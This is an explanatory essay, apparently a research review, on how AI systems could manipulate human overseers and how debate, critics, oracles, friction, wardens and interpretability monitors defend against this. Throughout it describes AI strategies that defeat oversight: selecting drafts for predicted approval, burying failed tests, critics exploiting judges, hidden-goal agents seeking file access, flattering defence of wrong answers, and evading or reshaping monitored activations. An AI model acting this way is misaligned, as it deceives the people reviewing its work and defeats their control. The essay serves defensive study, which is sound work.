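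Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems had less favourable results. The solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and increasingly exploited the judge during training. They attribute the difference partly to the starting point. The model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems, and its developers had limited how long it could reason, presumably to leave room for improvement. Both experiments indicate that a critic learns to exploit the judge if nothing restrains it, and they suggest that a solver can improve even while this happens.

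Before either result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that models trained by debating each other made their judge more accurate, after earlier work had found no significant benefit. Its debaters defended assigned answers, whereas Kenton's solver chose its own.

### What makes a critic useful

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested a setup close to the earlier example of a system with 300 drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems. The researchers then calculated how often the submitted solution would be right if the model drew up to 20 of the 50 and submitted the one its AI judge scored highest. This is like having a perfect model of the overseer, because the selection used the judge's real scores.

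On programming problems, selecting by the judge's score made approval more likely and correct answers less likely. On a set of visual logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The judge could tell good work from bad on these puzzles, so its predictability did no harm.

Adding a critic removed the problem on the programming tasks. When the judge read a criticism of each solution before scoring it, the best-scoring solutions were also more likely to be right. Letting the critic choose the most damaging of ten criticisms, instead of giving a typical one, made no measurable difference. But the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and sampling several answers can't reveal tricks that a model would learn only through long training.

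In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger AI debater with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. A critic could agree or disagree with the proposed solution, so no debater had to defend a position it judged false. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

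The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failures, the judge worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the transcripts the researchers reviewed when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but the engineer might likewise feel less need to run the tests if a second system has already reviewed the report.

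Elasky and colleagues also found that nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that further replies changed almost no verdicts. A reply did help the weaker judge in Kenton's experiment, but that was during training, when the prospect of a reply can change what the critic learns to write. A company that only wants a second opinion on a finished report may do nearly as well with one independent criticism as with a full debate.

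### When people are the judges

Two teams have compared debate with consultancy using human judges and questions with known answers. The judges answered a two-option question, heard from the AI systems, and answered again:

| Questions | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
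| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The first two rows come from Carro and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In one question, the judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. In debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the judge had a single adviser and could question it.

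Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 changed from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed from right to wrong. Of the 80 who talked to a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to a wrong one. Talking to the consultant did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker than these figures suggest. The debate group happened to start with more wrong answers, so it had more to correct. Its final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, but with groups this small, that gap could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that so few people in the debate group abandoned a right answer. Even so, more than four in ten of them were wrong after the debate, on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time.

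Combining the verdicts of several judges helped. For their analysis, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The members of a group never influenced each other. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%. In a separate condition, people discussed the question after reading the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

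Judges' confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Judgments made with a confidence of 85 or higher were correct 75% of the time, but these were only about a quarter of all judgments. A company could accept the confident verdicts, but would need to send the other three quarters or so for further checks.

AI judges gained much less. When the judges were assigned no beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using seven AI judges instead of three did not reliably improve the results.

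One likely reason is that the larger models already knew many of the answers, so a debate could give them little new information. Another is that judging debates may be unlike the tasks these models were trained on. In either case, results with AI judges may not predict how well people will judge debates. This is a problem for training, which relies mostly on AI judges and reward models.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

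In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The AI systems, all copies of GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources. The last two rows of the table give the overall results.

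Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the 4.7-point advantage could be chance. Debate made both groups more accurate by about 7 points. The advantages differed because the lone consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

The study also shows how much a lone adviser can influence a judge. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of these. In 83 sessions the positions were reversed, and the consultant talked the judge into the right answer 75% of the time. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but they still talked judges out of about half of their correct answers.

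Consultancy also left judges with badly misplaced confidence. Under the squared-error rule used earlier for the engineer's forecasts, they scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

In both studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Real AI systems are right much more often, and the people who check them know this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 people that a chatbot was usually but not always right, and gave each of them four hard questions, three of which the chatbot had answered correctly in advance. After questioning the chatbot, people were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all four of its original answers.

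Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They finished at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically significant. The arguments did help on questions the chatbot had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it is the most relevant comparison for oversight, because the engineer's company needs her to notice the reports that are wrong and may accept some extra mistakes on sound ones in return.

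In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants check an AI system's answers by doing research online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An engineer who looks for evidence about a report she already believes could also become more confident in it, even if it is wrong.

### Does style change the verdict?

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether one side can gain an advantage by arguing in a manipulative style. The researchers wrote debates about detective stories, using language models, in which one side accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used one of four devices:

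- anchoring on an idea introduced early
- logical fallacies
- unnecessary technical language
- excessive length

Each device appeared sometimes on the true side and sometimes on the false side, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story.

Among 369 human judges, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore shows that the devices worked as a group, but it doesn't establish which one a company should worry about most.

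The researchers first showed each debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulative writing that was selected for its effect, and are a poor estimate of how much ordinary rhetoric matters. But an AI system with a model of its overseer would also select for effect. It could use a model of her in particular, whereas the researchers used general-purpose language models and wrote the same text for everyone.

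When asked after their verdict, only 30% of judges correctly identified the biased side. These judges were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or they may have found it easier to see bias in the side they had already rejected.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference might come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because the true side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two.

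Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, while those who gave other kinds of reasons were right 46% of the time. Judges who were already on the right track may have had more evidence to cite. But if the evidence made the difference, it would help the engineer to ask both debaters for a test she can run and to give less weight to how well they write.

### How the results fit together

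A lone advocate can move a judge towards whichever answer it defends, but an opponent makes it harder to move the judge away from the truth. In both studies that compared debate with consultancy using human judges, debate led far fewer people to give up a right answer. In Kenton's training runs, the critic also kept the judge's verdicts closer to the true answers.

But debate may give the truth only a small advantage. In Carro's main experiment, people's final answers were right 57.6% of the time, 7.6 points better than chance. In the detective stories, rhetorical devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be subtracted, but their similar size suggests that style could sometimes cancel the benefit of having an opponent.

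In the detective stories, only one side had the devices. If both had used them, much of the effect might have cancelled out, as the theory of debate predicts for biases that favour neither position. But such effects may not cancel if one side can exploit the bias more easily. The judge's bias towards long arguments helped Kenton's critic more than the solver, because the critic wrote after seeing the solution, while the solver had to prepare for any possible criticism.

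On this evidence, the engineer could reasonably prefer a debate to a single report. She should keep the arguments short, make sure the critic knows the code at least as well as she does, and check the critic's claims herself. But the evidence doesn't show how well she would judge debaters that had learned her weaknesses.

### Debaters trained on their judge

No well-known experiment has trained debaters against a detailed model of human judges and then had those same people judge the debates. Each existing study leaves out part of this test. Wen's models trained on simple stand-ins for human judgement, and people then judged the results, but the models had no opponents. Kenton's debaters had opponents and trained on many verdicts from their judge, but that judge was an AI. Carro's debaters argued before human judges, but they had no training for the task and did not know what the judges believed.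 In the detective debates, the researchers chose the debaters' devices in advance.

A proper test would start with a few dozen consenting reviewers, each judging several hundred debates about changes to an isolated copy of some software. The researchers would use most of each reviewer's verdicts to build a model of that reviewer, then measure how well the model predicts the rest. If it predicted no better than the reviewer's average approval rate, a null result would mean little.

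They would then train debaters against the models, with the same word limit for everyone. In one condition, both debaters would have the model of the reviewer. In another, only the side defending the flawed change would have it. In a third, the debaters would use a model of reviewers in general, and in a fourth, a single trained advocate would argue without an opponent. If the theory is right, giving both sides the model should do much less damage than giving it to one. The comparison with the general model would show whether modeling a particular person adds anything.

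Most of the changes should be sound, as in ordinary work, so that reviewers have the same reason to trust the system as the engineer does. The researchers would need to count false approvals and false rejections separately, since a critic that always wins could prevent every false approval by getting all the sound changes rejected too. Distinguishing a 10% false approval rate from a 15% rate would take roughly 700 reviews of flawed changes in each condition.

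The reviewers would have to judge new debates at several points during training, because accuracy might rise before it falls, as it did for Kenton's unopposed solver. Scoring these later debates with the models of the reviewers would be less work, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewers themselves can be exploited. A debater trained against a model of the engineer may find a real weakness in her judgment or a mistake in the model. Either would raise its predicted approval, so only her own verdicts could show which it had found.

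## What friction and transparency can and cannot do

The engineer's company can change her working conditions without waiting for those experiments. It can add friction by slowing or shortening what the system sends her. It can also add transparency by telling her more about where a report came from or how the system produced it.

### What friction leaves in place

A night's wait before approval removes time pressure and defeats any plan that relies on catching her off guard at ten past five. A two-page cap limits the amount of text, which can matter a great deal. An AI persuader lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. Kenton and colleagues had to cap their critic's word count to stop it from winning almost every time.

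Within the two pages, though, the system still chooses what to say, and a rough count shows how little a length limit reduces that choice. A yes-or-no answer gives the system 2 messages to choose from. For free text, suppose each word carries about 5 bits of information, as if the writer had 32 equally likely options for every word (2⁵ = 32). Fifty words then carry 250 bits, so the number of possible messages is

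2²⁵⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷⁵

The 5 bits per word are an assumption, but with half as many there would still be more than 10³⁷ possible 50-word summaries. Cutting a 300-word summary to 50 words therefore still leaves the system more messages than it could ever search.

A company that wants to limit selection needs a much tighter format. Suppose each possible message independently has a 1% chance of being one that would get a flawed change past the engineer:

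| What the system may send | Possible messages | Chance that at least one would work |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2% |
| One of eight fixed answers | 8 | 8% |
| Five yes-or-no answers | 32 | 28% |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | over 99.9% |
| Fifty words of free text | about 10⁷⁵ | practically certain |

The table overstates the danger of free text, because most strings of fifty words are nonsense or near copies of each other, and near copies tend to fail together. But the system with 300 drafts shows that a few hundred distinct options can be enough. Under the earlier formula for the average gain from choosing among replies, the company would have to cut the number of replies from 300 to about eight to halve the gain.

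A tight format stops the system from tailoring an argument to the engineer, but the system can still lie. If she approves every change it calls safe, a false "yes" is enough to get an unsafe change approved. She still needs some other way to find out whether the answer is true.

### Two designs for an oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two oracle designs. As a worst case, it assumes that the system may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of the answers it could write would lead people to release it.

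In their low-bandwidth design, people draw up a list of allowed answers and leave out anything that might be dangerous. For example, the system might pick one stock from a list. It can't send its readers a message that isn't on the list, however well it predicts them.

Safe answers can become unsafe in combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the combined answer would be one of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half, and settle the first oracle's reward, before they ask for the second. A single oracle that plans across several questions creates the same problem, so its reward must depend only on the current question.

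The other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length and removes the reward for influencing whoever reads them. The engineer's company could use it like this:

1. The engineer asks how many of last month's payments would fail under the new code.
2. The system writes down a number.
3. A random device hides the number from everyone in, say, 1 case out of 100.
4. If the number is hidden, software runs the old payments through an isolated copy of the new code, counts the failures, and rewards the system for accuracy.
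5. Otherwise, the system gets no reward and the company shuts it down. Only then does the engineer read the number.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does, F is the true count, o is the system's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², the squared-error rule with its sign reversed. The system can earn something only when it has no reader, so a perfect model of the engineer is worth nothing to it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this in terms of incentives: what happens in the world where people read the answer has no effect on the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence that world.

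The oracle's answer, however, describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle publicly predicts 6, investors react and the company makes 7.8. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the prediction was hidden. Its error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

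That gap is welcome when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to make the forecast false by acting on it. A counterfactual oracle describes the outage that will happen if nobody hears the forecast, which is what the engineer needs to know.

The design suits only questions whose answers software can check afterwards without being manipulated. Training is also slow. If the company hides 1 answer in 100, the system needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples. The argument also covers only a system that pursues only this reward. A system that learned another goal in earlier training might still use a readable answer to influence the engineer, and only the low-bandwidth design would limit what it could say.

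### Making people think first

Few companies would accept an assistant that only picks from a list. A milder approach lets the system write freely but makes the reader think before accepting its recommendations. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. A further group had no AI. The results for finding the ingredient were:

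| | Right, all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly despite bad advice. But nearly half still followed the AI, and people would have done far better on those questions with no advice.

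Reflection didn't improve overall accuracy either. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to reflect were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once, so those who reflected may have rejected some good advice. If those rates held elsewhere, forced reflection would improve overall accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The engineer's company might want it anyway, since approving a bad payment change costs more than delaying a good one.

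The experiment didn't show which of the three versions works best, but against a system that predicts its reader, deciding first has an advantage that the others lack. If the engineer inspects the code and records a verdict before she opens the report, the report can't affect that verdict. The system can still try to change her mind afterwards, but she and her manager will know if it does. If she only waits 30 seconds for the report, she has no record of what she thought before reading it.

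The simulated AI's mistakes were also fixed in advance. An adversarial system could choose mistakes that reviewers would still miss after reflection, such as flawed code that looks sounder the longer the reviewer thinks about the wrong part of it. Reflection also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Other people went from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. A system that could choose its reviewer would have a reason to avoid people who enjoy hard thinking.

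### Sleeping on it

A cooling-off period puts hours or days between reading a recommendation and acting on it. No well-known experiment seems to have measured how much of an AI system's influence on a reviewer remains the next day. The closest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that most of the AI's effect on political opinions had faded months later, but payment changes can't wait that long.

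How much waiting a night would help depends on how quickly persuasion fades and how close the engineer was to refusing. Suppose that half of the 14 points the system added to her confidence in the earlier example faded overnight. Only those of the nine extra flawed reports in which her confidence started above 73% would still cross her 80% threshold. If her starting confidence in the nine was spread evenly between 66% and 80%, four or five would still cross it.

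The wait would reduce random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, but not systematic ones. If long lists of tests impress her on Tuesday evening, they will probably impress her on Wednesday morning too. A system that knows about the wait can also choose arguments that will still persuade her after it.

What she does during the wait may matter more than its length. Overnight, she could run a test or ask the security team. As with Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, a little outside information could reverse her decision. A company that adds a delay but gives her no time to investigate slows down its work and loses most of the benefit.

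### The costs of slowing everything down

Friction applies to honest messages too. If the system correctly warns that a fault is losing the company £1,000 an hour, but every change must wait twelve hours for approval, the wait costs the company £12,000.

A company can avoid some of this by making it quick to stop something and slow to start it. The engineer could then switch off a faulty service at once, while the repair waits until morning. But the company will want an exception for urgent repairs. An adversarial system would then have a strong incentive to present its changes as urgent, and it might be able to cause an emergency to justify them.

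People also tend to dislike the measures that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more participants liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One replied with a single sentence at a time, one hid its text after 15 seconds, and one answered only with questions. Participants took longer with all six than with an ordinary chatbot and found them more work, but they also felt that the writing was more their own.

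Participants found ways to adapt, and the same restriction helped some and obstructed others, depending on how they liked to work. Chen and Gero observed that friction was useful when the extra effort went into the task and an obstacle when it went into managing the interface. They had considered long waits but rejected them as out of proportion to a brief exchange with a chatbot.

Reviewers under deadline may bypass a slow tool by pasting the report into another chatbot or asking a colleague to approve it informally. The company would then lose its record of what they read. It makes sense to save the strongest friction for the few decisions that are hard to reverse, because people will tolerate a slow procedure more readily if they rarely have to use it.

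### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Transparency is meant to improve the reader's judgment without slowing her down. The simplest form is a label, which the European Union's AI Act requires on some AI-generated content.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100.

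The AI label made no detectable difference to how much the message raised support, although 94.6% of the people told that an AI wrote it believed this. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). People who saw the AI label also judged the message just as accurate as the others did.

Other experiments have been less clear-cut. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites one in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, and another in which disclosure made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality. Gallegos and colleagues used the phrase "expert AI model", which may have worked partly as a recommendation. They also corrected factual errors in the messages, so readers had no good reason to discount the messages because of an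 AI label.

A label of this kind does even less for the engineer, who already knows that an AI wrote the report. She would learn more from a label about how the system chose it, such as "This is 1 of 300 drafts, picked for its predicted chance of approval." That would give her good reason for doubt, because the persuasiveness of a report chosen this way is poor evidence of its quality. The company would have to take the information for this label from logs that the system can't edit.

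### Asking the system to explain itself

The engineer can also question the system about its report. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of professionals who did this. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, and in many of them the employees asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its recommendations.

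When consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it tended to defend the recommendation, even a wrong one. It first added statistics to support its original conclusion. When the consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. If they still objected, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

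Newer models may respond differently, and defending a correct answer is reasonable. The study describes what the model did under questioning but doesn't measure how many more bad decisions resulted. Still, the problem it identifies doesn't depend on the model's age, because an explanation is another output from the same system. A system that chose its report to win approval can choose its explanation the same way. The engineer's questions help it do this because each one reveals what she doubts.

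The meal experiment gives another reason for caution about explanations, because participants who saw them immediately did worst when the AI was wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that found explanations help when they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. An explanation of a code change meets that condition if it names the test to run and the line to look at, but not if it only gives three paragraphs on why the change is safe.

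A company can test an explanation by watching what the system does instead of asking it for more words. Tom Davidson describes one way, which he calls cross-examination, in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). Suppose a system wrote the payment code in an unusual way and gives speed as the reason, but the engineer suspects that it wanted to create a security hole. The company makes two copies of the system as it was just before it wrote the code:

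- The first copy gets the same task in a slightly different codebase, where the unusual method would still be fast but would not create a hole. If it no longer uses the method, speed probably wasn't the reason.
- The second copy gets a codebase where the method would still create a hole but would no longer be faster. If it uses the method anyway, speed again probably wasn't the reason.

To pass many such tests, the system would have to behave consistently across all of them, which is much harder than writing a plausible paragraph. The tests still rely on the copies not recognising them as tests.

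### A second AI that warns the user

Another form of transparency adds a separate system solely to point out manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) calls this system a warden. The warden reads the conversation between a person and an AI system, but not the AI's private reasoning. After each message from the AI, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a private note of two or three sentences with one concrete suggestion. It can't block anything, and unlike an opponent in a debate, it doesn't argue for its own answer.

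Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people each make four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could access, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the person's entire home directory. The AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

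The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios and 19 points in the hiring scenario, where the difference might have been due to chance. Giving the AI a profile of the person's personality and knowledge did not reliably help it, though the study was too small to rule out a useful gain.

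The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. In the hiring conversations, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of these wrong decisions did no harm, because people who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually offered to share the files the AI needed.

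The value of a warden depends on how common manipulation is. Half of the conversations in the study were adversarial. If only 10 in 1,000 were, then at the study's rates the warden would prevent 3.5 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. It would be worth having only if a bad decision did more than 24 times as much harm as a good one did good, which could easily be true for access to a payment database but is unlikely for a choice between two fonts.

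In a larger set of simulations, language models took the place of the people. Adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the model it was protecting, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. So a company may not need a warden as capable as the system it watches. Adversaries also succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained the problem than when it could send only a standard warning. Labels may do so little for the same reason. A reader who sees "An AI wrote this" has nothing to check, but she can learn what is wrong with a request from a note like "a website project doesn't need your whole home directory". The simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, though, so the size of this difference may not carry over to people.

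None of these adversaries had been trained to get past a warden, and their instructions didn't mention one. A system that could predict the warden would choose messages that got past it as well as influencing the human. In the human study, manipulation succeeded a little under half as often with a warden watching as without one. If the warden consistently misses certain kinds of manipulation, a system that selects among drafts could offset the warden's effect by writing roughly twice as many.

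### Training detectors on real manipulation

Davidson's proposal is meant to keep the detector ahead of the system it watches. Developers would first train an AI, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements the developers already know to be true or false. A second AI would study the transcripts and describe the techniques that worked so that a person could recognise them. The developers would then train smaller detectors to spot those techniques.

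The first AI would next try to manipulate people who had a detector's help, so it would have to find new techniques, which the developers would add to the detector's training. They would repeat this until the AI found no new techniques, and start again with each new generation of models. They would deploy the detectors but never the AI that had learned to manipulate people. The detectors would then have been trained on the techniques of AIs with more practice at manipulation than the deployed systems.

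The engineer's practice material would need to resemble her work. Asking online volunteers general-knowledge questions would reveal general tricks, but a system might use different ones on payment code. Davidson suggests using statements from real use that an AI critic had disputed and people had then investigated thoroughly enough to know whether they were true. Ideally, he would test these statements on the people who oversee the system, during their normal work.

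He doubts the method would work on a superintelligent system, and he acknowledges that some manipulation techniques may be impossible to explain to people. The method can also miss manipulation by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group the system is trying to undermine. That gap is serious for the engineer, because the easiest way to hide a flaw is to leave out the test that reveals it, and a detector that reads only the report will find nothing suspicious. He also warns that the research could do harm if the techniques leaked before anyone had defences against them, since people could use them on each other.

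### Evidence the system doesn't choose to give

Except for labels, all of these methods examine text that the system selected for its reader. People can also examine how the system arrived at that text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes "she skims after page ten, so the failed test goes on page eleven", anyone who reads this can see that it plans to hide the failed test from its overseer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers invest in monitoring such reasoning, but warn that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

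There are already signs of that fragility. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, takes this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

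One such tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns a model's activations into sentences. It uses two copies of the model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for closer reconstructions. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings with independent methods.

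Internal evidence differs in kind from a report or an explanation because it doesn't depend on what the system chooses to say. To pick one draft out of 300 for its effect on the engineer, a system has to compute something about that effect, even if it leaves this out of everything she reads. A better model of the engineer doesn't help the system hide that computation, because predicting what she will believe is a different skill from controlling how a monitor will read its activations.

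Reading the computation correctly is the hard part. These autoencoders are trained to produce descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the activation. The training doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so a useful description could still mislead a person. An honest system also uses a model of its reader, so a monitor has to distinguish "she will ask about the failed test, so explain it" from "she will miss the failed test if it comes late". Flagging the first would be as unwelcome as any of the warden's false alarms. Anthropic already uses monitors built on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to serve as the main defence.

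The advantage also disappears if training shapes the internal evidence. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects manipulation, the model might stop manipulating people, or it might continue but change its internal computation so that the monitor misreads it. Both avoid the penalty equally well. The monitor would then be in the same position as the human rater whose approval the system learned to win. A system that knew how the monitor worked might also be able to alter its own activations on purpose.

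Developers who never penalise a model for what the monitor finds can still accidentally select for models that evade it. Suppose 95 of every 100 training runs produce a model with a hidden goal, and the monitor catches 95% of those and never flags a good model. On average, about 5 bad models and 5 good ones pass, so a company that keeps retraining until a model passes will end up with a bad one nearly half the time. To keep the monitor's evidence useful, the company would have to investigate what went wrong in training after an alarm instead of just retraining.

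## What institutional checks can and cannot do

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether to investigate or just retrain the model. The team that wants to launch the model is badly placed to decide alone. Institutional checks work best when they divide such decisions among people with different knowledge, goals or powers, so that a system has to get past all of them.

Suppose the engineer's company now requires a second signature from its security team. The engineer and the security reviewer each pass 1% of flawed reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, a flawed report gets past both one time in 10,000. If a system writes 300 flawed drafts, there is a 95% chance that at least one would get past the engineer alone, but only a 3% chance that at least one would get past both reviewers. The system would have to write 30,000 flawed drafts to raise that 3% to 95%.

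People overseeing an AI system are less likely to make the same mistakes if they have different jobs. An engineer knows the code and wants to finish work. A security reviewer knows how past attacks worked and will be blamed for the next one. A finance manager may understand neither subject but can see where the money went and freeze payments. A report that plays down a change in access rights might reassure the engineer but alarm the security reviewer. If the system sends them different versions of the report, they can compare them.

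But suppose the reviewers share half their mistakes, so that 0.5% of flawed drafts would get past both. The system then has a 78% chance of having at least one such draft, and the second signature adds much less protection than the company thinks.

### Five reviewers with one blind spot

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of juries in 1785. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

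0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94

All five reviewers may share a blind spot, such as what happens when two payments arrive at the same moment. If they all misunderstand it in the same way, they will give the same wrong answer, and five reviewers will be no better than one. Voting can even make things worse if each reviewer is more likely than not to miss the problem, as in the earlier example with three engineers.

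The company might never notice the reviewers' shared blind spot in its records. Suppose it covers 5% of ordinary cases, where all five reviewers are always wrong, and each reviewer is right about 84% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, and the majority is right 92% of the time, close to the 94% expected if their errors were independent. But if a system sent only cases from the blind spot, the majority would be wrong every time.

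In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, applies this reasoning to debate. Voudouris argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. The jury helps when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but combining their votes can amplify a bias they share.

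Human errors seem partly independent, since majority votes were more accurate than single judges after the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. But those debaters were not trained to find weaknesses that several judges share. Such weaknesses probably exist, because the rhetorical devices in the detective stories shifted verdicts without being tailored to the reader.

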